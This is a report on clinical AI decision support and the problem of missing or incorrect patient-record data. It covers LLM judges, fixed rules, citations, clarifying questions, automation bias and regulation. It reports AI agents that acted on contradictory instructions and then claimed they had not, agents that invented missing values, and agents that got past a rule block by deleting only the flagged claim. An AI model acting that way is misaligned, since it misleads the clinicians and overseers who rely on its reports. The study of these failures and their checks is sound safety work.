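The experiment is a good reason to distrust safety tests on synthetic cases, but it is less convincing as evidence that instructions harm patients. If a careful prompt led a team to suggest a kidney test that no single model had proposed, the measure might count that sensible suggestion as misinformation. Sharma checked whether the instructions had merely made the answers longer and found no support for that explanation. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had by far the largest increases, and the increase was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the four. Sharma also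 worked alone and declares GAIF-4 as a competing interest, though he does not report that it did better than the others.

The experiment also cannot show that defects in the records caused the reversal, because real intensive-care summaries differ from invented cases in many ways and Sharma did not compare good summaries with bad ones.

### Telling a model not to guess

A more specific instruction tells the model not to assume facts that nobody has established. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction with questions from patients rather than clinicians. While waiting for the last stage of skin cancer surgery, 73 patients practised a 14-step dressing change on a mock wound. In total, they asked 171 questions to a voice assistant operated by a researcher.

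The test involved no patient charts, but the models again lacked necessary information. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 67 depended on something that the written procedure could not settle. For example, one patient asked "Is this the tape?", but the assistant had no camera and could not see it.

Bali and colleagues later put the same questions to seven LLMs with three levels of context. When the models had only the conversation so far, 68% of their replies contained at least one error. Adding the full procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding a four-page handout on wound care reduced it to 55%.

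The extra context also led to new mistakes. In 35 cases, a model moved on to a later step before the patient had finished the current one only when it had the full procedure. In seven cases, a model did so only without the full procedure. The procedure described what normally comes next, but not how far this patient had got. A model that receives a treatment protocol along with a chart might similarly assume that the patient has already had the blood test the protocol requires.

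The researchers then told the models not to infer anything unobserved about the patient and not to move on early. The average error rate across the three levels of context fell from 62% in the first round to 47.5%. Some of that improvement may be due to newer models, which made up three of the six in the second round. Every model still made errors on more than a third of the questions.

In the first round, even with the handout, the most common problem was incorrect medical or procedural advice rather than guesses about the patient. The error rates are approximate because GPT-4o marked the replies, and its judgement of whether a reply contained an error matched the human judgement about 84% of the time.

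The reference answers, which a medical professional helped write, usually did more than decline to answer. The answer about the tape described what it looks like, so that the patient could check. Similarly, a system without a recent kidney result could tell the doctor which results would make metformin unsafe.

### A second model as judge

Instructions rely on the model to check its own output. Many developers instead use an LLM judge, a second model that compares the output with its source and flags problems. Judges can catch much of the invented material. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, an AI agent produced 728 false patient statements and measurements in simulated consultations. A filter based on Llama 4 blocked 532 of them (73%). The other 196 still affected the diagnosis in 149 of the 214 consultations.

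Two modified versions of the agent invented less, and the filter blocked a slightly larger share of what they did invent. With the better version, the filter still missed 94 inventions, in 36% of consultations. A filter that misses a quarter of inventions is much more useful when the model rarely invents anything.

More elaborate systems have also done better than simpler ones given the same information. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that a multi-agent system advising on strokes hallucinated less than a single model (20.6% against 33.6%) and omitted less (24.5% against 38.5%). In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), three intensive-care physicians questioned two systems built on the same LLM about the same patients. They raised safety concerns about 2.4% of the monitoring agent's answers and 8.2%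 of the simpler system's. Both studies compared whole systems, so they can't show how much any one check contributed, but they show that better use of an unchanged record can make answers safer.

However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the scribe audit *One note in three*, found that judges are much better at noticing what is wrong in a note than what is missing from it. The team took notes that matched the transcripts of their consultations and made 500 flawed copies, each with one error. They removed a fact, such as an allergy, from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

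They then tested eight versions of an LLM judge. A judge ranked a pair correctly if it scored the flawed copy lower than the correct note, which would happen half the time by guessing. The eight versions ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

In practice, a judge has to assess a note without a correct copy to compare it with. The best-performing version flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other versions flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the correct ones.

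Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. A judge can search the transcript for an invented drug and fail to find it, but it has no particular claim to look up when asked whether anything is missing.

The researchers tried asking for a score instead of a verdict, asking eight times and combining the answers, and having software rewrite the prompt, but these changes made little difference. They also tested the judge that their own company uses, whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes the judge flagged to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of correct notes with all three versions of the prompt.

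Judges in general may do somewhat better than this. The eight versions ran without reasoning and with a strict limit on answer length, which Fox and colleagues chose to reflect the budgets of real products. When they gave one of the same prompts to a Gemini model whose reasoning can't be turned off, it flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission and at most 3.6% of the correct ones. This test changed both the model and the reasoning, so either could explain the improvement.

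### Looking for named facts

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces one vague question with dozens of specific ones, such as whether the note mentions the patient's clindamycin allergy. Fox and colleagues built a system that does this in separate steps. The prompt-rewriting software also produced a prompt that used this method, but it worked poorly until the researchers let the judge reason.

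| Check | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check facts in one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best of these misses most omissions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have one omission each. The single prompt would flag about 111 of them, along with 43 correct notes. Of the 846 notes that passed, 189 (about 22%) would still have an omission, compared with 30% of notes before the check.

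Both methods also did poorly when a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one of the statements. This is less worrying, since a careful reader could still find the other. A bigger practical problem is that the cut-off scores that worked on the test notes did not work on 261 notes from real scribe products, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the check on its own notes. Fox and colleagues also sell evaluation software, so they have an interest in the result. A physician reviewed ten disputed notes and sided with their stepwise system on all of them, but that physician was one of the paper's authors.

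The method should suit decision support when the relevant fact is in the chart. A judge could list the facts in the chart and check whether the advice took account of each. This might reveal that the NHS model had recommended supplements for a 90-year-old on the palliative care register, or that a summary had left out the old ulcer.

A list drawn from the chart would not include a constraint that is missing from the chart. To detect that a chart has no kidney test, the judge would need a list based on the decision, covering everything a doctor should know before prescribing metformin. Clinicians wrote criteria like these by hand for *CliniCARE-Bench*. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether a judge would do better with such a list than with a general instruction to look for gaps, but their results suggest it would.

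### Fixed rules

Fixed rules are older and simpler than LLM judges. The software checks a prescription against the coded allergy list, or a dose against the range for the patient's recorded weight, and blocks the prescription or raises an alert if it finds a conflict. The same input always produces the same result, and persuasive wording has no effect.

Rules work particularly well for checks that are easy to specify but LLMs handle unreliably. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which six LLMs made 1.2 million requests to a record system and often failed to notice that the data belonged to a different patient. Ordinary software can compare two patient numbers every time, though that wouldn't catch a consent form that someone had uploaded to the wrong file.

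Most of the defects that make a rule fail are therefore in the fields it reads. An allergy rule that reads only codes would have missed the five Madrid patients whose allergy was recorded in free text. A dose rule would approve a dose based on a wrongly recorded weight, and it would also approve the correct dose of a drug the patient should not have.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested rules and a second model together. In October 2026, six current LLM agents did paperwork for a simulated radiology department, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. The agents wrote entries for the record and did not give advice. The researchers created 48 synthetic cases and, for 43 of them, a second version in which one document contained a misleading statement.

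Every agent worked through all the cases three times. The first time, the system had only basic protections, such as access permissions and a check that the data belonged to the right patient. The second time, the researchers added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for instance, whether a cited report existed and was the current version. The third time, an LLM with access to the same documents as the agent also reviewed every entry that passed the rules.

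| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic protections only | 19.4% | – | – |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| With fixed rules and an LLM checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the two checks prevented about a third of the serious errors. The rules alone had an effect small enough to be due to chance, but they did catch some dangerous mistakes. In one case, a scan showed a blood clot in the lung, and nobody had recorded telling the treating doctor. According to an older X-ray report, someone had passed on a different finding by phone. One agent added that finding to the entry for the scan, which could have led readers to think the doctor already knew the scan's results. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report came from another examination.

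About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about a task's status if the researchers had not defined a check for that task. This rule involves the same trade-off as withholding penicillin from everyone with a blank allergy field. The agents could revise a blocked entry, so the share of tasks they completed correctly did not detectably fall. But in a hospital, each unnecessary block might take up a clinician's time.

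Even when at least one block was justified, a serious error remained in 41 of 170 attempts. Sometimes the agent had deleted only the claim that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

The misleading documents were the hardest to guard against. Agents made a serious error in 25.0% of the attempts that included a misleading document without the extra checks, and in 17.4% with both checks. In one case, the department's own report placed a collapsed lung on the right, and a letter from another hospital placed it on the left. The rules could verify that the letter existed and belonged to the right patient, but not that it was correct.

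These were failures to handle conflicting documentation. The agents also had the department's report, so they could have asked for clarification, and the checker could have required them to. Eminovic and colleagues tried a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two of the agents, but it did no better than the original. They suspect the remaining errors came from misleading statements that looked well supported.

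The choice of agent made more difference than the checks did. On the same documents and with only the basic protections, the rate of serious errors ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Radiologists revised all the cases, but Claude Opus 5.5 had helped draft them, which may have favoured the Claude agent. The researchers also wrote the misleading statements, so the error rates can't be applied to real departments.

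### Answers tied to sources

Another common guardrail is to retrieve relevant documents and have the model base its answer on them, usually with citations. Its value depends on the kind of document the system retrieves.

Medical reference works help fill gaps and correct errors in a model's knowledge. In *MedMisBench*, web search made Gemini 3.1 Pro far better at resisting false medical claims, and the wound-care handout had a similar but smaller effect. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, describes three in which complete clinical data or an external knowledge base markedly reduced errors. *Trust but Verify* (2026) proposes a system that audits a model's answers against up-to-date regulatory databases. This check could have corrected the NHS model's description of a heart drug as an opioid.

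None of these sources contains information about the individual patient. A drug database can show that ibuprofen is dangerous for someone with a history of bleeding ulcers, but not whether a particular patient has that history.

Citations to the patient's own record, like those in Duke's Scout, make it easy to check that a statement comes from the chart. This should expose many hallucinations, but it doesn't protect against false entries in the chart itself. In the radiology experiment, 58% of the serious false statements that agents wrote after receiving a misleading document cited that document. Anyone who checked only whether the citation supported the statement might have approved them.

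A citation could make a false entry more convincing, because the reader sees that the answer has a source. The citation still helps a clinician who opens the document and notices that it is an old letter from another hospital. But this check requires a record that can be traced to its origin, and the Essen export rarely named an author.

Citations don't help detect omissions, since they attach only to statements the model made. If a summary leaves out the ulcer letter, all of its citations can still be correct.

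### Leaving the calculation to ordinary software

In hybrid systems, the LLM extracts facts from the chart, and conventional software calculates the dose, the risk score or the age of a test result. The software always calculates the same result from the same facts, which removes one source of the variation between runs that the NHS model showed.

The weak point is where the LLM passes information to the calculator. If the LLM finds no mention of a stroke and passes on "no stroke", the calculator will add up the CHADS2 score correctly but may still put the patient in the wrong risk group. Most of the errors in *ClinDet-Bench* came from assumptions like this rather than from bad arithmetic. Wrong entries are as much of a problem. The dates in Essen's system often disagreed with those in the documents, and software that calculates a result's age from a wrong date will get the age wrong even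 if its arithmetic is correct.

The software therefore needs to allow "unknown" as a value for every input. Vera Zúñiga's program made far fewer dangerous errors when it recorded unknown inputs as unknown instead of treating them as normal. Part of that improvement came from letting the program query a simulated clinician, but it could request the right facts only because it had recorded them as unknown.

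Few decisions have a formula as clear as a risk score, so hybrid systems can take over only part of decision support. For metformin, ordinary software could withhold the recommendation unless the record has a kidney result from, say, the past year. That rule would work without any judgement about how worrying a missing result is. An LLM's confident answer couldn't override it, though someone would still have to arrange the blood test.

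## Can asking, checking other sources or human review close the gap?

The doctor who wanted to prescribe ibuprofen could ask the patient, "Have you ever had a stomach ulcer?" and get the answer without searching nine years of letters. Remedies like this can supply facts missing from the record, but they take time and can introduce new errors.

### Asking before deciding

A model that can ask questions still has to notice that information is missing, choose a useful question and use the answer well. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested this on 50 synthetic patients with 49 different diseases between them. They showed three models a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the facts about each patient, which made 200 situations. Each model could choose a diagnosis from a list, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician, but it didn't know how much was hidden. If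 it asked, it picked one question from a list, received the answer from the patient's file and then had to diagnose or hand over the case.

Given the same facts, at least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B asked for more facts in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of them, and still did so in 50% when it had them all. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the facts. Nobody had worked out the best action for each situation, so these figures don't show which model judged its own uncertainty best.

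Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen chose good questions. They compared the answer to its question with the answer to a random one in the 105 situations where Qwen asked and there was still information to reveal.

| After one more fact | Qwen's own question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 71 (67.6%) | 60 (57.1%) |
| Made the correct diagnosis | 46 (43.8%) | 40 (38.1%) |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

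Qwen's own questions led to 11 more diagnoses overall, six right and five wrong. The new information affected how often it gave a diagnosis more clearly than it affected its accuracy, though both differences could be due to chance. These results give clinicians little reason to trust an answer more because the system asked a sensible question first.

The option to ask also reduced the number of correct diagnoses. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong. Part of the drop comes from the experiment's rules. In 25 of the 50 cases with complete information, Qwen asked a question that nobody could answer, and the case ended there. In a clinic, someone would tell the system that there was nothing more to know. But the figures also imply that wrong diagnoses rose slightly, by five in 150, in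 the cases with facts missing, where asking should have helped.

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better in Vera Zúñiga's emergency cases, but it is a stronger model and had a list of the inputs each risk score required. An open-ended diagnosis has no such list. Qwen was also limited to one question, and the extra analyses covered no other model.

### Acting with a detail missing

Asking matters more when a system can place orders as well as give advice, because a question asked after the order may come too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of computer tasks, such as rebooking a flight or transferring money. In each pair, one version gave the agent everything it needed, and the other contained a single change that made it wrong to go ahead. To pass, an agent had to complete the first version and refuse or ask for clarification in the second.

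When the change removed a necessary detail, the models passed between 34% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 69% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the pairs. They did worse when the agent came across conflicting evidence, and no model passed more than 40%. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it had not. A clinical agent that failed in both ways might stop a patient's blood thinner, discover that the chart doesn't specify the replacement, and report that it had changed nothing.

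The tasks were not medical and the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the rates can't be applied to current clinical systems. Still, a hospital can use ordinary software to reject a dose order without a weight, rather than rely on the agent to hold back when information is missing. The software should also require the source of the weight, because in an earlier test that Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite, agents made up missing values instead of asking for them.

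### Two lists that disagree

Hospitals already have a procedure, called medication reconciliation, for correcting one unreliable part of the record. A nurse, doctor or pharmacist works out what the patient actually takes, using the patient's own account, the pharmacy's records, the general practitioner's list and ideally the medicine packets. They then compare this list with what the hospital has prescribed. The Dutch nurses who visited older patients at home did the first of these steps for research.

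Software can compare lists quickly, but a comparison shows only that two entries disagree. Suppose the general practitioner and the pharmacy each have a record of whether a patient takes a blood thinner, each record is right for 90% of patients, and their errors are independent. The practitioner's record is right and the pharmacy's wrong for

0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

of patients, and the reverse is true for another 9%. Among patients whose records disagree, then, each record is right half the time. EHR-Inspector, the checker that compares notes with tables, has the same limit.

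If the practitioner's record were right for 95% of patients and the pharmacy's for 80%, the practitioner's would be correct in 83% of disagreements. A system could use that figure to weigh conflicting records, but someone would first have to measure both error rates by checking the records against real patients.

A third source, such as the patient, can help decide between two equally good records that disagree. If the patient is also right 90% of the time, the record they agree with is right 90% of the time. This works only if the patient answers from memory or from the medicine packets, because a list printed by the practitioner just repeats the practitioner's record.

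Agreement between lists can also mislead. Pharmacy records show that the patient collected the tablets but not whether they took them, and both lists can include a drug the patient stopped taking months ago because it made them dizzy.

### New tests and old letters

A new measurement can replace a doubtful entry. If a chart says 85 kg but the patient weighs 58 kg, weighing them will reveal the error. A new blood test shows how well the kidneys work today, even if the old results are contradictory or missing. Tests can also be wrong, for example if a sample is mislabelled, and they mostly describe the present. A kidney test won't show that a patient once had an ulcer, and no test will show whether a frail patient wants more treatment.

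Records from other providers are better for checking a patient's medical history. In Madrid, linking hospital and primary care records would have shown hospital doctors the allergies that only primary care had recorded, but it would also have spread any false allergy labels from one system to the other. An outside letter is sometimes less independent than it looks, for instance when a hospital copies its list of medicines from the referral letter.

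The patient is often both the best source and the easiest to consult for facts that nobody wrote down, such as the allergies in the penicillin example.

### Reviewers with and without the patient

Reviewers who know the patient can add facts that are not in the chart, and those who read only the chart can still contribute their judgement.

A pilot trial in Kyoto shows the value of human review in isolation, because the patients were fictional and the doctors had only the records to work from. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians produced discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited LLM drafts and nine wrote the documents themselves. Raters who did not know the source preferred the edited drafts on most measures of quality and gave the lowest scores to unedited drafts. The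 Kyoto department helped develop the software, so it had an interest in the result. The raters also judged the documents against the simulated records, which were correct by design.

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far better than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department that compared 58 AI-drafted discharge documents with 59 conventional ones. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

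A doctor who has just seen the child may notice an invented finding but miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because the wrong expansion is still a real medical term in a plausible place. Human reviewers, like models, could therefore have trouble with ambiguous entries. Reassuringly, none of the errors left in the final records was rated as seriously consequential, but zero in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

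Omissions are another weak point. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 discharges in which physicians used the AI's text in 57% of their final notes. It identifies missing details as the main remaining concern.

A second reviewer may find what the first one missed. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), residents short of time at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, edited drafts of the hospital course written by AI or by physicians. They changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, but the senior physicians who then read the edited versions flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to a source.

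### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* illustrates this with an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

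These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so they did not lack information. They could evidently read such images, since they did well when the suggestion was right. The figures probably overstate the problem in practice, because the researchers set out to win the radiologists' trust and then made almost a third of the suggestions wrong.

Training doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those who received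 advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%, and after adjustment the difference was 14 points.

That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the drop on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

Less experienced clinicians seem to be both helped and harmed most by AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help.

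Defects in the record are very hard to verify. These trials tested whether clinicians overrule advice that conflicts with the evidence in front of them, and often the clinicians did not. None of the trials planted an error in the chart itself. When the chart is wrong, the advice agrees with the evidence the reviewer sees, so the reviewer has even less reason to object. Even with the patient in the room, the clinicians in Kenya followed more than half of the assistant's harmful advice.

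One way to reduce the bias is to have the clinician write down a diagnosis or plan before seeing the model's. Another is to ask the reviewer to do something specific with the patient, such as reading the allergy list aloud to them, instead of asking only for a general check of the output. Both methods take more time than signing off on the output.

### The price of checking

Review can use up the time that AI was meant to save. In the Kyoto trial, editing an AI draft of a discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one by hand, but editing a draft referral took about 53 seconds more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Writing a referral by hand took under three minutes, so AI had little time to save. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar result for messages to patients, where access to AI drafts increased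 the time physicians spent reading and did not change the time they spent replying.

Tired doctors may also stop opening an optional check, leaving it unused at the end of a night shift, when they most need it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial in which emergency doctors consulted an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on.

Automatic alerts avoid that problem but cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many needless alerts learn to dismiss even the important ones. A more sensitive alert system can therefore protect fewer patients. In an invented example, a system raises 100 alerts a day, ten of them important, and clinicians act on 40% of the alerts they see, so they catch four problems. If a more selective version raises only 15 alerts, eight of them important, and clinicians act on 80%, they catch six or seven, even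 though the software misses two. The radiology checks that Eminovic and colleagues tested would be a poor basis for interrupting doctors, because about two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary.

Questions from an AI system can also cause alert fatigue. Users of a model like Qwen, which asks for more information in half of the cases where it already has everything it needs, would soon learn to click past the question. The best filter is probably for the system to ask only if the possible answers lead to different decisions. It also helps to build the question into the clinical workflow. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review, distinguishes decision support that is part of the workflow from passive alerts, though it didn't study alert fatigue itself. For example, a doctor can order a kidney test with one click if a ready-made order appears beside the metformin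 prescription, while a warning that kidney function is unknown leaves the doctor to work out what to do.

### Emergencies, ward rounds and routine reviews

Whether the rule calls for deferring depends on the setting, because delay is much more harmful in some settings than in others. The table is a rough guide to what is practical.

| Remedy | Emergency | Ward round | Routine review |
|---|---|---|---|
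| Ask the patient or family | One or two decisive questions, if anyone can answer | Yes | Yes, if the review includes the patient |
| Reconcile all medicines | After urgent treatment has begun | Yes, soon after admission | Yes, before changing long-term drugs |
| Repeat a measurement or test | Only if the result arrives in minutes | Yes, often the same day | Yes, over days or weeks |
| Get outside records | Only through a linked system | Yes, for decisions that can wait | Yes |
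| Review by someone who knows the patient | Seldom available | Usually available | Depends on who does the review |

Even in an emergency, a short question can be worth the delay. Asking someone with a suspected heart attack about aspirin allergy takes a few seconds. If the patient is unconscious and alone, the clinician may be able to choose a treatment that is safe whether or not the allergy exists. If there is no such treatment, waiting for better records could be more dangerous than acting without them, and an AI system should still give advice while flagging the missing information as a risk.

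Most of these remedies work well on ward rounds. The patient is present, a nurse has usually spent hours with them, and the laboratory can often return a result before the next dose is due. The system can raise all its open questions together at the bedside, which interrupts staff less than separate alerts. Advice that arrives while the doctor is still talking to the patient has a similar advantage, although *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports signs of overreliance on suggestions given this way.

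Routine reviews allow the most thorough checks, because a few days' delay rarely harms a patient whose treatment has been stable for years. But in a review of exported codes like the one in the NHS study, there is no patient to ask and nobody to call, so the extra time doesn't make the checks more thorough.

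## Who is responsible when the input data are wrong?

Suppose a nurse at a clinic mixes up two patients and records "no known drug allergies" for a woman who is allergic to penicillin. The clinic sends her records to a hospital, where a doctor treats her for a sinus infection. The hospital's AI system reads the entry and recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The doctor prescribes it, and she goes into anaphylactic shock. The system made no mistake, since amoxicillin would have been a reasonable choice for a patient without the allergy.

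AI rules mostly govern how developers build, test and describe their software. The duty to keep an entry like this one correct comes from older rules on medical records and data protection, and whether the woman gets compensation depends mainly on negligence law.

### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, advise health professionals rather than patients, and let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations.

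The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It replaced the 2022 guidance, which was also nonbinding, on 6 January 2026, and the agency issued a corrected version on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the law.

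The hospital's system could well be exempt from the FDA's device rules. The FDA counts drug-allergy warnings as exempt if they meet all four conditions. It also doesn't intend to enforce the rules against software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, as long as that antibiotic is the only suitable option and the software meets the other conditions. The last condition may be harder for an LLM to meet, because the FDA wants the developer to explain in plain language how it built and validated the product.

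To meet that condition, the FDA recommends that developers state which inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have. It also recommends that the output alert the clinician to "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram isn't exempt, partly because the clinician can't tell which information from the record the software used.

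This is good advice for missing constraints if the developer has listed the right inputs. It would not have helped the woman with the allergy, because her entry was not missing, corrupted or unexpected. The doctor would have seen "no known drug allergies" given as the basis for the recommendation and found it convincing.

The FDA expects sources such as clinical guidelines to be independently verified as accurate and complete, but it has no similar test for the patient information in a chart. The exemption from device regulation relies on the clinician's review, which can't expose a false entry if the clinician reads only the chart. The FDA recognises that clinicians may not have time for this review, so it still regulates software that warns of sepsis or a stroke as a device.

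Separate federal rules cover record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a certified system that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about that tool, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that they cover who built and paid for the tool, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers decide whether a product counts as predictive, and ONC does not check.

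These requirements are about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October, takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The source attributes were still formally required in early December. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed dropping them.

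Hospitals will find it harder to compare models without this information, but it would not have helped the woman with the allergy, because the attributes describe the model and its training data, not her chart. The certification rules in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) also require certified systems to be able to run decision support on allergies, medicines and problems that arrive with a referral or transfer. That helps when the hospital's own list has a gap, as in Madrid, but in her case it would have passed on the clinic nurse's mistake.

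The federal rules that come closest to requiring a correct entry are much older than LLMs. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must keep accurately written records, and the privacy law HIPAA lets patients ask for corrections. Neither rule entitles an injured patient to compensation, so the woman would normally have to sue for negligence under state law to get it.

The doctor would be an obvious defendant, because it would be hard to argue that reading the chart was enough when the doctor could have asked the woman herself. The clinic could also be liable, since employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. The case against the developer looks weakest, because the software worked as intended. The woman's lawyers could still argue that a safe product would have prompted the doctor to ask her about allergies. Few courts have ruled on AI advice of this kind, so it is unclear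 how a jury should divide the blame.

### European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for the data a model learns from and the data it reads in use. Under Article 10, the data sets that developers use for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The woman's chart was not in any of these data sets, so Article 10 would not help her.

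Her chart is input data, which the Act defines as the data on which a system bases its output. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system professionally. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control those data.

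Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but it omits the wording about errors and completeness that the Act uses for training data. An allergy entry is relevant to a prescription whether it is true or false, and representativeness is a property of a group of patients, so it means little for a single entry. A hospital could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 26 and still give the model a false allergy status.

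The deployer's duty covers only data it controls, which leaves another gap. The hospital can correct its own chart, but it had no control over what the clinic's nurse wrote. If the software's developer decides which notes the model receives, the hospital may not control that selection either. The Act doesn't specify how thoroughly a hospital must check entries it imports from elsewhere.

None of this applies to clinical systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 10 and 26. The new dates depend on the type of system:

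| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

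Software that gives prescribing advice will usually fall under the 2028 date, because European law generally classes software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the Omnibus deal confirmed that the AI Act applies to such devices, which manufacturers had been unsure about. A private hospital may avoid the duty on input data entirely if it installs a system before August 2028 and never significantly changes the system's design.

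The European rule that best fits the false entry is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force and is not specific to AI. It requires organisations to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. Patients can demand corrections and claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. To avoid liability, the clinic would have to show that it was not responsible for the harm, which would be difficult if its nurse had confused two patients. The hospital has a better defence, because it had no obvious reason to doubt the entry.

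The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon change the developer's position. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove that the software was defective, but not that the developer was careless. The directive does not treat mere information as a product, so the allergy entry could not itself be the defect. The woman would have to argue that people are entitled to expect the software to ask for confirmation before it recommends penicillin. That expectation seems reasonable, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on it.

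### United Kingdom

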